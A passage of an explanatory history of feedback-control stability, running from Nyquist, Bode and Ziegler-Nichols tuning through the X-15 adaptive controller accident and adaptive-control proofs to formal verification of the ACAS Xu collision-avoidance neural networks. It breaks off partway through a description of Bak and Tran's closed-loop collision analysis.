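Peterson, Kreer and Ware (1934), in *Regeneration Theory and Experiment*, explain the rule with an argument close to Routh's. The loop is L(s), here K/(s + 1)³. Each growing motion corresponds to a solution of 1 + L(s) = 0 in the right half of the complex plane, where real parts are positive. As a point travels once around the border of that half-plane, an arrow from a solution to the point makes one full turn if the solution lies inside the border and no net turn if it lies outside. As a result, 1 + L(s) makes one full turn for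 every growing motion. The distant part of the border adds nothing, because L is zero there. The rest of the border is the imaginary axis, where s stands for the pure tones that the engineer measured. The number of turns the curve makes around −1 is therefore the number of growing motions.

Unlike Routh's test, this does not require writing down the loop's equation. Bode once worked out that the equations for an amplifier he had just designed were of order 55.

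### Gain margin and phase margin

The curve also shows how close a stable loop is to hunting. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the curve reached −1. At K = 4 it is 2. The phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the curve to −1 at the frequency where the returning strength is exactly 1. At K = 4 it is 180° − 153° = 27°, equivalent to a delay of 0.38 time units at that frequency.

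| K | Gain margin | Phase margin | Extra delay before hunting | Each swing, relative to the last | Share of a steady disturbance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 68° | 1.54 | 12% | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 27° | 0.38 | 39% | 20% |
| 6 | 1.33 | 10° | 0.12 | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 1 | 0° | 0 | 100% | (hunts) |

Raising K from 4 to 6 removes a little more of a steady disturbance but reduces the tolerance for delay by more than two thirds. An engineer who measured only the steady error would see only the improvement.

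### A loop that fails when its gain is lowered

Turning the gain down makes the loop in the table safer and can stop a microphone from howling, but it can make other loops unstable. The loop K(s + 1)²/s³ is stable only when K is above 0.5, because its equation is s³ + Ks² + 2Ks + K = 0 and Maxwell's condition requires K × 2K to exceed K. At ω = 1, a tone returns exactly half a cycle late and 2K times as strong, so subtracting it reinforces the original. With K = 1, the tone comes back doubled, yet the loop is stable and each swing is about 36% of the one before. With K = 0.25, the tone comes back at half strength, but each swing is about twice as large as the last.

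Engineers call such a loop conditionally stable. Its gain can drop without anyone adjusting it, because tubes age and an overloaded amplifier magnifies large signals less than small ones. A conditionally stable loop can therefore run steadily until one large disturbance overloads it. The effective gain then falls, the loop becomes unstable, and the growing swings keep the amplifier overloaded.

Nyquist predicted that some amplifiers would go from stable to unstable, back to stable and perhaps to unstable again as their gain rose. Peterson, Kreer and Ware tested this on a three-stage amplifier designed for the purpose. They measured its Nyquist curve from 500 to 1.2 million cycles per second, then lowered the gain step by step. The amplifier oscillated, stopped, oscillated again and stopped again. These changes occurred within one decibel, or about 12%, of the predicted gains.

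### What the verdict takes for granted

With Nyquist's theorem, engineers can use a finite set of measurements to determine whether an amplifier is stable under every small disturbance, including those nobody tried. Peterson, Kreer and Ware needed three to six hours to measure a precise curve, and a few minutes to get a rough one on an oscillograph screen. The curve also gave them the stability margin, which they could not have found by waiting to see whether the amplifier oscillated.

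The verdict depends on assumptions that the measurements do not check. The loop has to be linear, and its behavior must not change after the test. Nyquist's original proof also requires the response to die out when the loop is open, which is why the three-integrator loop above needed Maxwell's condition or a later extension of Nyquist's. At the break, the engineer has to connect equipment that loads the circuit as the missing connection did, so that opening the loop does not disturb it. The result also covers only the loop that was opened. Peterson, Kreer and Ware describe an amplifier with paired tubes, which has a second path that can oscillate even when the measured one cannot.

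The engineer must also know what the curve does between the measured points and beyond the last one. Nyquist included an example in which a mistake about this reverses the conclusion about stability. An idealized network weakens high frequencies but never blocks them completely, however high they go. With enough gain, its curve leaves the critical point outside, which suggests that the circuit is stable. Any real version has a little stray capacitance, which eventually brings the curve back to zero by a route that encloses the critical point, so the real circuit oscillates.

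### Bode's limits

A designer with a measured curve may want to reshape it so that feedback is strong at useful frequencies and negligible just above them. Bode proved in 1940 that, in an ordinary circuit, the lag at a given frequency depends on how steeply the feedback's strength falls around it, so a steeper fall brings more lag. A strength that falls as 1/ωⁿ brings a lag of about 90° × n. A phase margin of 30° allows a lag of at most 150°, so n can be at most 5/3. At that slope, the frequency must rise 16-fold for the strength to fall from 100 to 1. A 60° margin requires a 32-fold rise. Designers of telephone amplifiers therefore had to control the behaviour of their circuits far above the frequencies callers used.

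Another of Bode's results concerns disturbances. Feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω by the factor S = 1/|1 + L|, and the controller helps wherever S is below 1. If the loop is stable even when open, and its strength falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, then for any stable linear design

∫ log S dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero up.

Negative values of log S at some frequencies must be balanced by positive values at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place raises the surface in another. In the loop K/(s + 1)³ with K = 2, feedback cuts a steady disturbance to a third but amplifies disturbances at the worst frequency about 1.7 times. With K = 4, it cuts the steady disturbance to a fifth but triples disturbances at the worst frequency. If the plant is unstable without control, the total of log S over all frequencies is positive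 instead of zero, so the controller must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them.

A bench test can show that one design magnifies some disturbances, but even tests of a thousand designs cannot show whether a better one would avoid this. Engineers can use Bode's integral to answer that question for all linear controllers, including ones that have not been built.

### Sperry's autopilots and Minorsky's ship

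Elmer Sperry, an American inventor, filed patents between 1907 and 1914 on gyroscopic devices for stabilizing and steering ships. A heavy ship keeps turning after the rudder is straight, so an experienced helmsman turns the rudder back early. Sperry built an "anticipator" to copy this. In 1914 he and his son Lawrence demonstrated their aircraft stabilizer in Paris. Four gyroscopes kept a platform level, and the stabilizer moved the aircraft's control surfaces whenever the aircraft tilted relative to the platform. It used derivative action, a correction that depends on how fast the error is changing, and it adjusted its gain to the aircraft's speed. Bissell quotes the judgement that these features came from Sperry's intuitive understanding of the system and had no theoretical foundation. By the mid-1930s several airlines flew long routes with Sperry autopilots.

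A theory of steering was available by then. Nicholas Minorsky had studied the problem in the Russian Navy, emigrated to the United States in 1918 and published his analysis in 1922. He recommended combining proportional action (a correction in proportion to the error) with integral and derivative action. A simplified ship shows why all three help. Let J be the ship's inertia and c the water's resistance to turning, and let P, I and D be the strengths of the three actions. The equation for the heading is then

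Js³ + (c + D)s² + Ps + I = 0,

and Maxwell's condition becomes (c + D)P > JI. Integral action is needed to cancel a steady push from the wind, but too much of it makes the ship weave. Derivative action makes room for more. With J = 1, c = 0.5 and P = 1, I must stay below 0.5 when there is no derivative action, and below 1.5 when D = 1.

Few people read Minorsky. Bissell explains that engineers at the time relied much more on experience and intuition than on theory.

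### Factory controllers

Åström's *Automatic Control Emerges* reports that the United States had more than 600 instrument companies by the mid-1930s. Their early pneumatic controllers had so much gain that an error of 1% of the scale could move a valve from fully open to shut. Many manufacturers advised customers to send only part of the steam through the automatic valve and the rest through a valve set by hand, which limited how much the controller could do.

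In 1931 the Foxboro Company announced the Stabilog, which combined proportional and integral action. Bennett reports that it sold slowly until Foxboro relaunched it in 1934 with a brochure that explained how it worked. Minorsky had explained the use of a derivative term in 1922, but derivative action reached the factories by accident. At a rayon plant, the cellulose turned fluffy during processing and insulated the thermometer, so the temperature readings lagged and the control loop oscillated. Ralph Clarridge of the Taylor Instrument Companies remembered that a restriction he had once put in a controller's air line had given its output a kick whenever the target changed. He tried the restriction at the plant on 20 March 1935, and it worked. Taylor called the effect "pre-act".

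In 1939 Taylor began selling a controller on which the customer could adjust all three actions, and nobody had a method for choosing the settings. Two of its engineers supplied one. Ziegler and Nichols (1942), in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*, begin by conceding that mathematics would be the best approach, but say that the average engineer has no time to plough through it. Their alternative is a test on the running plant:

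1. Switch off integral and derivative action.
2. Raise the gain until a small oscillation neither grows nor dies away. Note this "ultimate" gain and the period of the oscillation.
3. Set the gain to half the ultimate value.

On their example process, the ultimate gain was 10 pounds per square inch of air pressure for each inch of pen movement, and each oscillation took 0.8 minutes. The swings grew at a gain of 11, while at 5 each swing was a quarter the size of the last, which they considered a good compromise between oscillation and offset. For controllers with integral action as well, they cut the gain to 45% of the ultimate value and derived the integral setting from the period of oscillation.

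Step 2 finds the gain at which Nyquist's curve passes through −1, and step 3 gives the loop a gain margin of 2. For the loop K/(s + 1)³, step 2 finds a gain of 8 and step 3 sets K = 4. Ziegler and Nichols thus found the most useful point on Nyquist's curve without drawing the curve. The rule is less reliable at predicting how quickly oscillations die out. At K = 4, each swing is 39% of the last, well above the quarter that Ziegler and Nichols promised. They published one example and left out their other laboratory and field results, so a reader in 1942 could not tell how often the promise held.

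### One theory for both groups

Hardly anyone saw that a steering engine and a telephone amplifier posed the same problem. Harold Hazen of MIT published a theory of position-control devices in 1934 without analyzing stability, although he seems to have known of Nyquist's work. Bode thought the two fields were very different. A typical regulator was highly nonlinear but led to an equation of no more than about the fourth order, while an amplifier was nearly linear and of enormous order. Amplifiers were also much faster to test. One cycle took a ten-thousandth of a second at 10,000 cycles per second, but most of a minute in Ziegler and Nichols's process, where measuring a whole response curve would have been slow.

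The war brought telephone engineers, mechanical engineers and mathematicians together, as the US government paid them to automate the aiming of anti-aircraft guns, which could take up to 14 people by hand. Albert Hall of MIT applied Nyquist's criterion to gun drives in a 1943 thesis, which stayed confidential until after the war. The Swedish company ASEA was still designing controllers without the criterion around 1950. One of its engineers, Erik Persson, recalled that when a design proved unstable, "we were at a loss". They could tell that a design was unstable by solving the equation, but Nyquist's curve also shows which frequencies cause the instability and therefore what to change.

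### How engineers tune factory loops today

Engineers still tune some controllers by trial, even though a theory is now available. Control Guru, a training website, describes Ziegler and Nichols's method as still widely used, and Parker, an equipment maker, says that trial and error remains in use for low-performance systems, mostly in process control. These are impressions from people in the trade, which are weaker evidence than a survey of plants would be.

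In *Travels in Process Reality*, Åström calls the 1942 method a good idea with bad execution, because two numbers carry too little information about the process. He and Tore Hägglund developed an automatic replacement. Hägglund writes in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control* that the instrument finds a simple model of the process in the frequency range that matters, without prior information. During the test, an on-off switch replaces the controller, and the loop settles into a steady oscillation. The engineer can limit the size of the oscillation by choosing a small step for the switch. If the switch moves its output by d either way and the measurement swings by a either way, the ultimate gain is roughly 4d/(πa). The method still requires a test on the plant, but theory determines which test to run and how to interpret the result.

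### When trial and error is enough

Ziegler and Nichols's method involves deliberately bringing a working plant to the edge of instability. That is sensible when each swing takes most of a minute and a pen records it on a chart, because the operator has time to turn the gain back down, and the worst likely result is a spoiled batch. It would be reckless to set up an autopilot this way with passengers aboard. An amplifier failure on the bench did little harm, but instability was harder to notice because Black found that amplifiers usually oscillated at frequencies outside the useful range, where a listener might not hear the tone.

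The rule also requires that lowering the gain be safe. Ziegler and Nichols assumed that any oscillation dies away below the ultimate gain, which is true of K/(s + 1)³ and probably of most factory processes. It is false for K(s + 1)²/s³, where the steady oscillation appears at K = 0.5 and halving the gain, as the rule prescribes, produces swings that double with every cycle.

A separate safety device makes safety depend less on the controller's tuning. If a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the controller does, the claim that the boiler will not burst depends mainly on the valve, and a badly tuned loop wastes steam. The hand-set bypass gave factories a weaker form of this protection. A safety device works only if it can cope with the worst the controller can do and does not share the controller's faults, so a relief valve that takes its reading from the controller's broken gauge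 adds no protection.

Finally, the test has to cover the conditions the plant will meet. Ziegler and Nichols warned that a controller "perfectly adjusted for one load condition may start oscillating under another". They advised tuning it under the most difficult load and accepting sluggish control the rest of the time. Factory operators usually know which load that is and can schedule the test for when it occurs.

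## The adaptive flight controller of the X-15

Ziegler and Nichols's advice to tune for the most difficult load doesn't suit an aircraft that flies from thick air into near-vacuum and back within minutes. In the 1960s NASA and the US Air Force tried a controller that retuned itself in flight, Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96, on the third of the three X-15 rocket planes. It adjusted only one gain for each of the three axes, so it learned far less than a neural network does. But as with a learned controller, its settings came from experience rather than an engineer's calculation, and it flew before anyone had a general stability theory for self-tuning controllers.

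### How the MH-96 set its gain

When the pilot moved the stick, an electronic model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate. The controller then moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference between this rate and the actual one. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely.

The highest usable gain depends on the pressure of the oncoming air, which for the X-15 ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). For example, the loop K/(s + 1)³ hunts, or oscillates without settling, at K = 8. If thin air cuts the effect of the tail surfaces to a tenth, the limit rises to 80. When the aircraft descends, the limit returns to 8, and a gain still set at 80 is ten times too high.

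Engineers could have stored a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes. The MH-96 needed no such table, because it looked for the limit itself:

1. While the loop is calm, a motor raises the gain.
2. A filter picks out any oscillation near the frequency at which the loop begins to hunt.
3. A circuit compares the size of that oscillation with a preset level.
4. If the oscillation is above the level, the motor lowers the gain.

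This is Ziegler and Nichols's search for the ultimate gain, repeated without pause and without their final step of halving the result. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the aim as a gain margin of nearly zero. (Milton Thompson had flown the X-15 himself.)

The method works only if oscillation at that frequency is a reliable sign of excessive gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements also contain that frequency, and they made the controller cut its gain too far. More dangerously, a large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limits and hide the small oscillation, and the gain then rose past the critical value. Thompson and Welsh report that the gain was usually not at its critical value, and that this mostly had no consequences.

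### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961 and made 65 flights. NASA counted two persistent failures that affected its performance, and the pilots noticed only one of them. Technicians found eight more failed components on the ground. Pilots preferred the MH-96 to the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s when returning from space, because it damped oscillations before the aircraft reached thicker air. In a simulator, it made the aircraft flyable with aerodynamics that no pilot could handle unaided.

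The 65 flights behind this record add up to only about 13 hours, since an average free flight lasted about 12 minutes. A count of broken components also leaves out hunting, which can happen when every component works. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the case NASA describes in detail, the pilot had made only a modest pitch command, but the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees a second, so once the pitch loop was using that full rate, none was left for roll.

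### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence of events on the last flight, which Major Michael Adams flew.

| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | Arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 81 | Adams reports two malfunction lights |
| 93–113 | He rocks the wings for an experiment and banks too far; the nose starts to drift right |
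| 141 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have dropped out |
| 164 | The aircraft passes its peak, at about 261,000 feet |
| 178 | He switches to the left-hand stick, which fires the control rockets directly |
| 212 | He says the controls seem "squirrelly" |
| 234 | He reports a spin |
| 263 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 270 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their top speed |
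| 287 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The MH-96 contributed to the accident twice. Near the top of its flight, the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 switched them on when its average gain passed 90% of the maximum, a sign of thin air, and off when the gain fell below 60%. By Thompson and Welsh's account, the electrical noise kept pushing the gain down, so the rockets were off for most of the time above the atmosphere. No cockpit light showed that they were off. After switching to the left-hand stick, Adams turned the nose further the wrong way, until the aircraft was flying sideways and began to spin.

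During the spin, large commands and fast rotation hid the signal that would have lowered the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air with its pitch gain far too high. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees and back at 26 degrees a second, so each cycle took about a second and a half. After about eleven cycles the forces broke the aircraft apart, and Adams died.

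### Pilot, displays and controller

The Air Force–NASA accident board judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications, possibly because he misread the display, was distracted or had vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board treated vertigo as a contributing factor and recommended a heading display for the control room.

NASA reviewed the accident again decades later. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The review put more weight on the equipment and the ground crew. The main attitude instrument did not show which of its two modes was on, and Barshi and colleagues found that Adams's responses fitted the wrong mode. They found no evidence that disorientation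 had impaired him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, though this does not rule it out later in the flight. Ground controllers had seen erratic data from the first minute but kept telling him that he looked "real good". Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been saved if the ground controllers had aborted it.

They also conclude that the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that it probably would not have started if Adams had disengaged the controller when he changed sticks, as the procedure required. Thompson and Welsh had reached a similar conclusion in 1970, writing that the adaptive feature was not solely to blame but could not be "absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such real-life complications.

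The earlier flights gave little warning because none had combined a spin, maximum gain and a rapid return to thick air. The experiment's motor had also flown on the X-15 without trouble at lower altitudes, so engineers accepted it for every altitude, but its high voltage caused arcing only in thin air (NASA, 2015). The two brief losses of roll control were better evidence than all the uneventful flights because they exposed the mechanism that later proved fatal.

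Better analysis could have helped, even without a full theory. The 2014 review predicted the oscillation with describing functions, an approximate method from the early twentieth century. The method replaces a component with limits, such as the tail's drive, with a gain and lag that depend on the size of the oscillation. It then checks whether an oscillation of that size can sustain itself. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, said that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation.

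### A reconstruction with a modern controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how the interaction between aircraft and controller might have caused the crash, and whether a newer adaptive controller would have prevented it. An earlier version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, gives the details. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings, so they pieced together the order of events from radio transcripts. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. Their simulated X-15 then drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, fell into a spin and developed an oscillation that kept the MH-96 from recovering. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the escape from the spin. The newer controller, which has a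 stability proof, completed the simulated flight with the same fault.

The simulation shows that such a fault could have led to a similar crash. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967, because Thompson and Welsh, who had the flight data, traced the trouble to falling gains and disarmed rockets rather than a weakened tail surface. The 2008 paper also claims that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely with a modern controller. One simulated fault cannot support that claim, especially since the new controller's equations allowed for exactly that kind of fault and the simulation did not include a pilot misreading a display.

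### Proofs for controllers that adapt

The simplest early adaptive method, the MIT rule of 1958, changed each setting in the direction that reduced the squared error at that moment. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, explain that the rule could cause instability, especially when there was a lag between the error and the adjustment. In the 1960s researchers began to derive the adjustment rule from a Lyapunov function instead, so that the design ensured stability.

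A small example shows how. Suppose a plant follows dx/dt = ax + u, where u is the control and nobody knows a. The plant should imitate a model, dm/dt = −3m + r, where r is the command. The controller applies u = r − kx and adjusts k as it runs. The ideal gain would be a + 3, but the controller cannot calculate it. Let e = x − m be the error and g = k − (a + 3) the amount by which the gain is wrong. Subtracting the two equations gives

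de/dt = −3e − gx.

Now let the controller change its gain at the rate dk/dt = γex, where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation, and consider V = e² + g²/γ. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2e(−3e − gx) + 2gex = −6e².

The terms containing the unknown g cancel, so V never rises. The error and the gain therefore stay bounded, and if the command is bounded, the error goes to zero. The gain need not reach its correct value, because V stops falling once the error is zero, even if g is nonzero.

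By about 1980 several groups had extended such proofs to higher-order plants in which the controller measures only the output. The standard proofs assumed that the designer knows an upper limit on the plant's order, how many of its lags stand between control and output, and whether a positive control pushes the output up or down. They also assumed that the plant has no internal motions that grow while its output looks steady. The basic theorems further assumed that the unknown numbers stay constant and that no outside disturbance acts on the plant.

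### Rohrs's counterexample

In 1982, and at greater length in 1985, Charles Rohrs and colleagues studied how a controller behaves when the plant has slightly more dynamics than the designer assumed. The designer's model was 2/(s + 1), a single lag of one second. The real plant multiplied this by 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds about 0.13 seconds of lag and leaves slow signals almost unchanged. The controller was meant to make the plant respond like 3/(s + 3) by adjusting a feedback gain k and a gain h on the command.

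For the designer's model, k = 1 and h = 1.5 give exactly the desired response, and every positive k is stable. The real loop has the equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0,

so by Maxwell's condition it is stable only while 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458k, or k < 17.03. An engineer who fixed k at 1 would have had an ample stability margin and might never have noticed the missing dynamics.

The adaptive controller did not keep k near 1. In one test the command was constant at 2, and a disturbance of 0.5 sin(16.1t) acted on the output. The resulting ripple appears in both the error and the output, so their product, which drives k, contains the square of the ripple. Because a square is never negative, this term pushes k upwards on average. Meanwhile h adjusts to keep the average output close to the target, and nothing brings k back down. At this frequency, feedback multiplies the disturbance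 by 1/(1 − k/17.03). The ripple's amplitude is 0.53 at k = 1, 1.0 at k = 8.5 and 4.2 at k = 15, so k rises faster as it approaches the limit of 17.03. In the simulations, k drifted upwards until the loop became unstable.

Another test used only the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), with no disturbance. At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant returns a signal exactly half a cycle (180 degrees) late and 17.03 times weaker. The desired response lags by only 79 degrees, and no stable pair of gains can produce that from this plant. The only gains that match the desired response at that frequency are h = 0 and k = 17.03, at which the loop oscillates on its own. Adapting to this command therefore drew the controller to the edge of instability.

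The plant that Rohrs and colleagues used broke the proofs' assumption about order, so their result did not reveal a mistake in the proofs. But every real plant has some dynamics that its model leaves out, so the theorems alone could not support a safety claim about any of them. Although 16.1 radians per second is the worst frequency for this plant, other frequencies still give a ripple whose square is positive, so they slow the drift without reversing it. A stronger objection than the choice of frequency is that the commands contained too little information for the controller to learn the plant properly.

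One group of remedies therefore relied on commands that vary enough to keep the learning accurate, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. This can conflict with good control. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet engineer, had pointed out in 1960 that a controller facing an unknown system must both probe it and act cautiously. An airliner's controller, for example, cannot keep moving the tail surfaces to measure their effect, because the motion would shake the passengers.

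Other remedies changed the learning rule:

- A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be only noise.
- Leakage adds a term that pulls each gain back towards a chosen value. This limits drift but can leave the gain slightly wrong even when there is no disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularization in machine learning, which discourages extreme settings during training.
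- Projection puts a ceiling on the gain.

Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, judged that most earlier replies to Rohrs were qualitative or held only near a particular state. They proved that with projection the error stays bounded for any bounded command, though not that it shrinks to zero, for a class of missing dynamics that includes Rohrs's. Their theorem requires a ceiling high enough for every plant the controller might have to control and low enough for the missing dynamics, which in Rohrs's example means below 17.03. The designer must therefore know something about the dynamics that the model leaves out.

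A proof of boundedness also doesn't show how close the system is to failure. In his thesis, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) notes that ordinary gain and phase margins do not apply while a controller is adapting, and calls the lack of such guarantees the main obstacle to using adaptive control in safety-critical aircraft. He calculates substitutes for these margins numerically.

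### Doyle's optimal controllers

Fixed controllers can have the same weakness. By the 1970s the standard method for controlling a linear plant with noisy sensors was LQG. It estimates the plant's state from the measurements, then applies a feedback rule that minimises a weighted sum of error and control effort. Under mild conditions the resulting loop is stable if the model is right. When the controller can measure the whole state directly, the loop also stays stable if its gain is halved or increased by any amount. In 1978 John Doyle showed that no such margins are guaranteed when the controller relies on an estimator.

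He proved it with an unstable plant that has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu.

The sensor measures only x₁, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer takes to be 1. Let q stand for both the penalty on error and the assumed strength of random disturbances. The recipe then gives feedback and estimator gains that both equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the loop can be stable only if

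1 − (f − 2)/f² < m < 1 + 1/f².

With q = 60, f is 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable. With q = 9,996, f is 102, and an excess of 0.01% is enough. Raising q can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though each controller is optimal and stable for its own model. Engineers can still use LQG safely, but they have to calculate the margin of each design.

NASA combined the two approaches for its Space Launch System, a rocket whose control software borrows from the X-15. According to NASA, the rocket has a fixed-gain controller and an adaptive part that raises the gain when errors grow too large and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The engineers kept the adaptive rule simple and tied it directly to classical stability margins. In 2013 they tested the controller on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, including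 extreme cases.

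## Neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally chose its manoeuvres from a large table. Engineers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together the networks contain about 600,000 learned numbers, all fixed before take-off, whereas the MH-96 adjusted three gains in flight. Researchers have since proved many statements about these networks, but have also shown that an aircraft obeying them can collide.

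### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu decides whether an unmanned aircraft, the "ownship", should turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. It has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

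The designers calculated the best advisory for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. The networks that compress it need less than 3 megabytes. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored work on this compression, including *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

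The system has a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until separation is lost. Each network passes the other five inputs through six layers of 50 units and gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so for any given input a unit is either on, passing its sum forward, or off, outputting zero.

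Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If 1.5 million points were spread evenly over five inputs, they would form a grid with only about 17 values of each input. One encounter passes through many points, but even a hundred times as many points would give only about 43 values of each. A network also produces advisories for inputs between the tested points, and Katz and colleagues point out that simulations cannot rule out wrong advisories there.

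### How splitting covers every input

A network with two units shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2,

and suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so their difference must lie between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too crude to settle the question. They allow for the first unit being at 2 while the second is at 0, which no single x produces.

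Now split the inputs at x = 1, where the second unit switches on:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The output therefore always lies between 0 and 1, and the specification holds. Splitting the inputs helps because the network reduces to a linear formula in each case, so the x's can cancel. If we had split them but still bounded the two units separately, the right-hand half would have given a range of 0 to 2.

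Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the specification's conditions but gives a forbidden output. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists, which proves the property. In the example, an output above 1.5 leads to a contradiction in both halves. In the left half, x would have to be above 1.5, but it is at most 1. In the right half, 1 would have to be greater than 1.5.

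An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so checking every on-off combination would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Reluplex starts with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and temporarily ignores the rule relating each unit's output to its input. It then repairs violations of that rule one at a time, and splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, which can fix them as on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

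They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every network would also solve a large family of notoriously hard puzzles. One such puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 when at least one of the alternatives a, b and c is true, and 0 when none is. A network that adds up this expression for n clauses can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a fast method for all such puzzles. But the result concerns the hardest networks anyone could build, and a particular network may be much easier.

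### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on most of the 45.

| Situation and required output | Result | Run time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proof for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proof for 1, violations in 35 | 23 |
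| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proof for 42 | 7.8 |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Proof for 42 | 3.5 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proof for 1 | 5.4 |
| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | Proof for 1 | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 | – |
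| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violation in 1 | 11 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Proof for 1 | 28 |
| Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | Proof for 1 | 5.5 |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 violations and five failures to reach an answer. The researchers later judged 35 of the violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. In those cases the specification was at fault. The remaining violation was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

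Some of the proved properties guarantee less about safety than their descriptions suggest. One covers an intruder approaching from straight ahead, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a closing speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If the two aircraft were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but no advisory could prevent the collision by then.

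### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of these properties is about a single run of a network. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how the ownship moves after an advisory, what the networks advise a second later, and so on until the aircraft have passed each other. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore verified the networks and the aircraft together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

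The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft receiving advisories followed each one exactly and at once, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart. A near-collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near-collisions:

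1. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, heading, speed, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the near-collision.
4. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained, which meant the group was unreachable, or until the aircraft were back at their starting distance, which meant a collision was possible.

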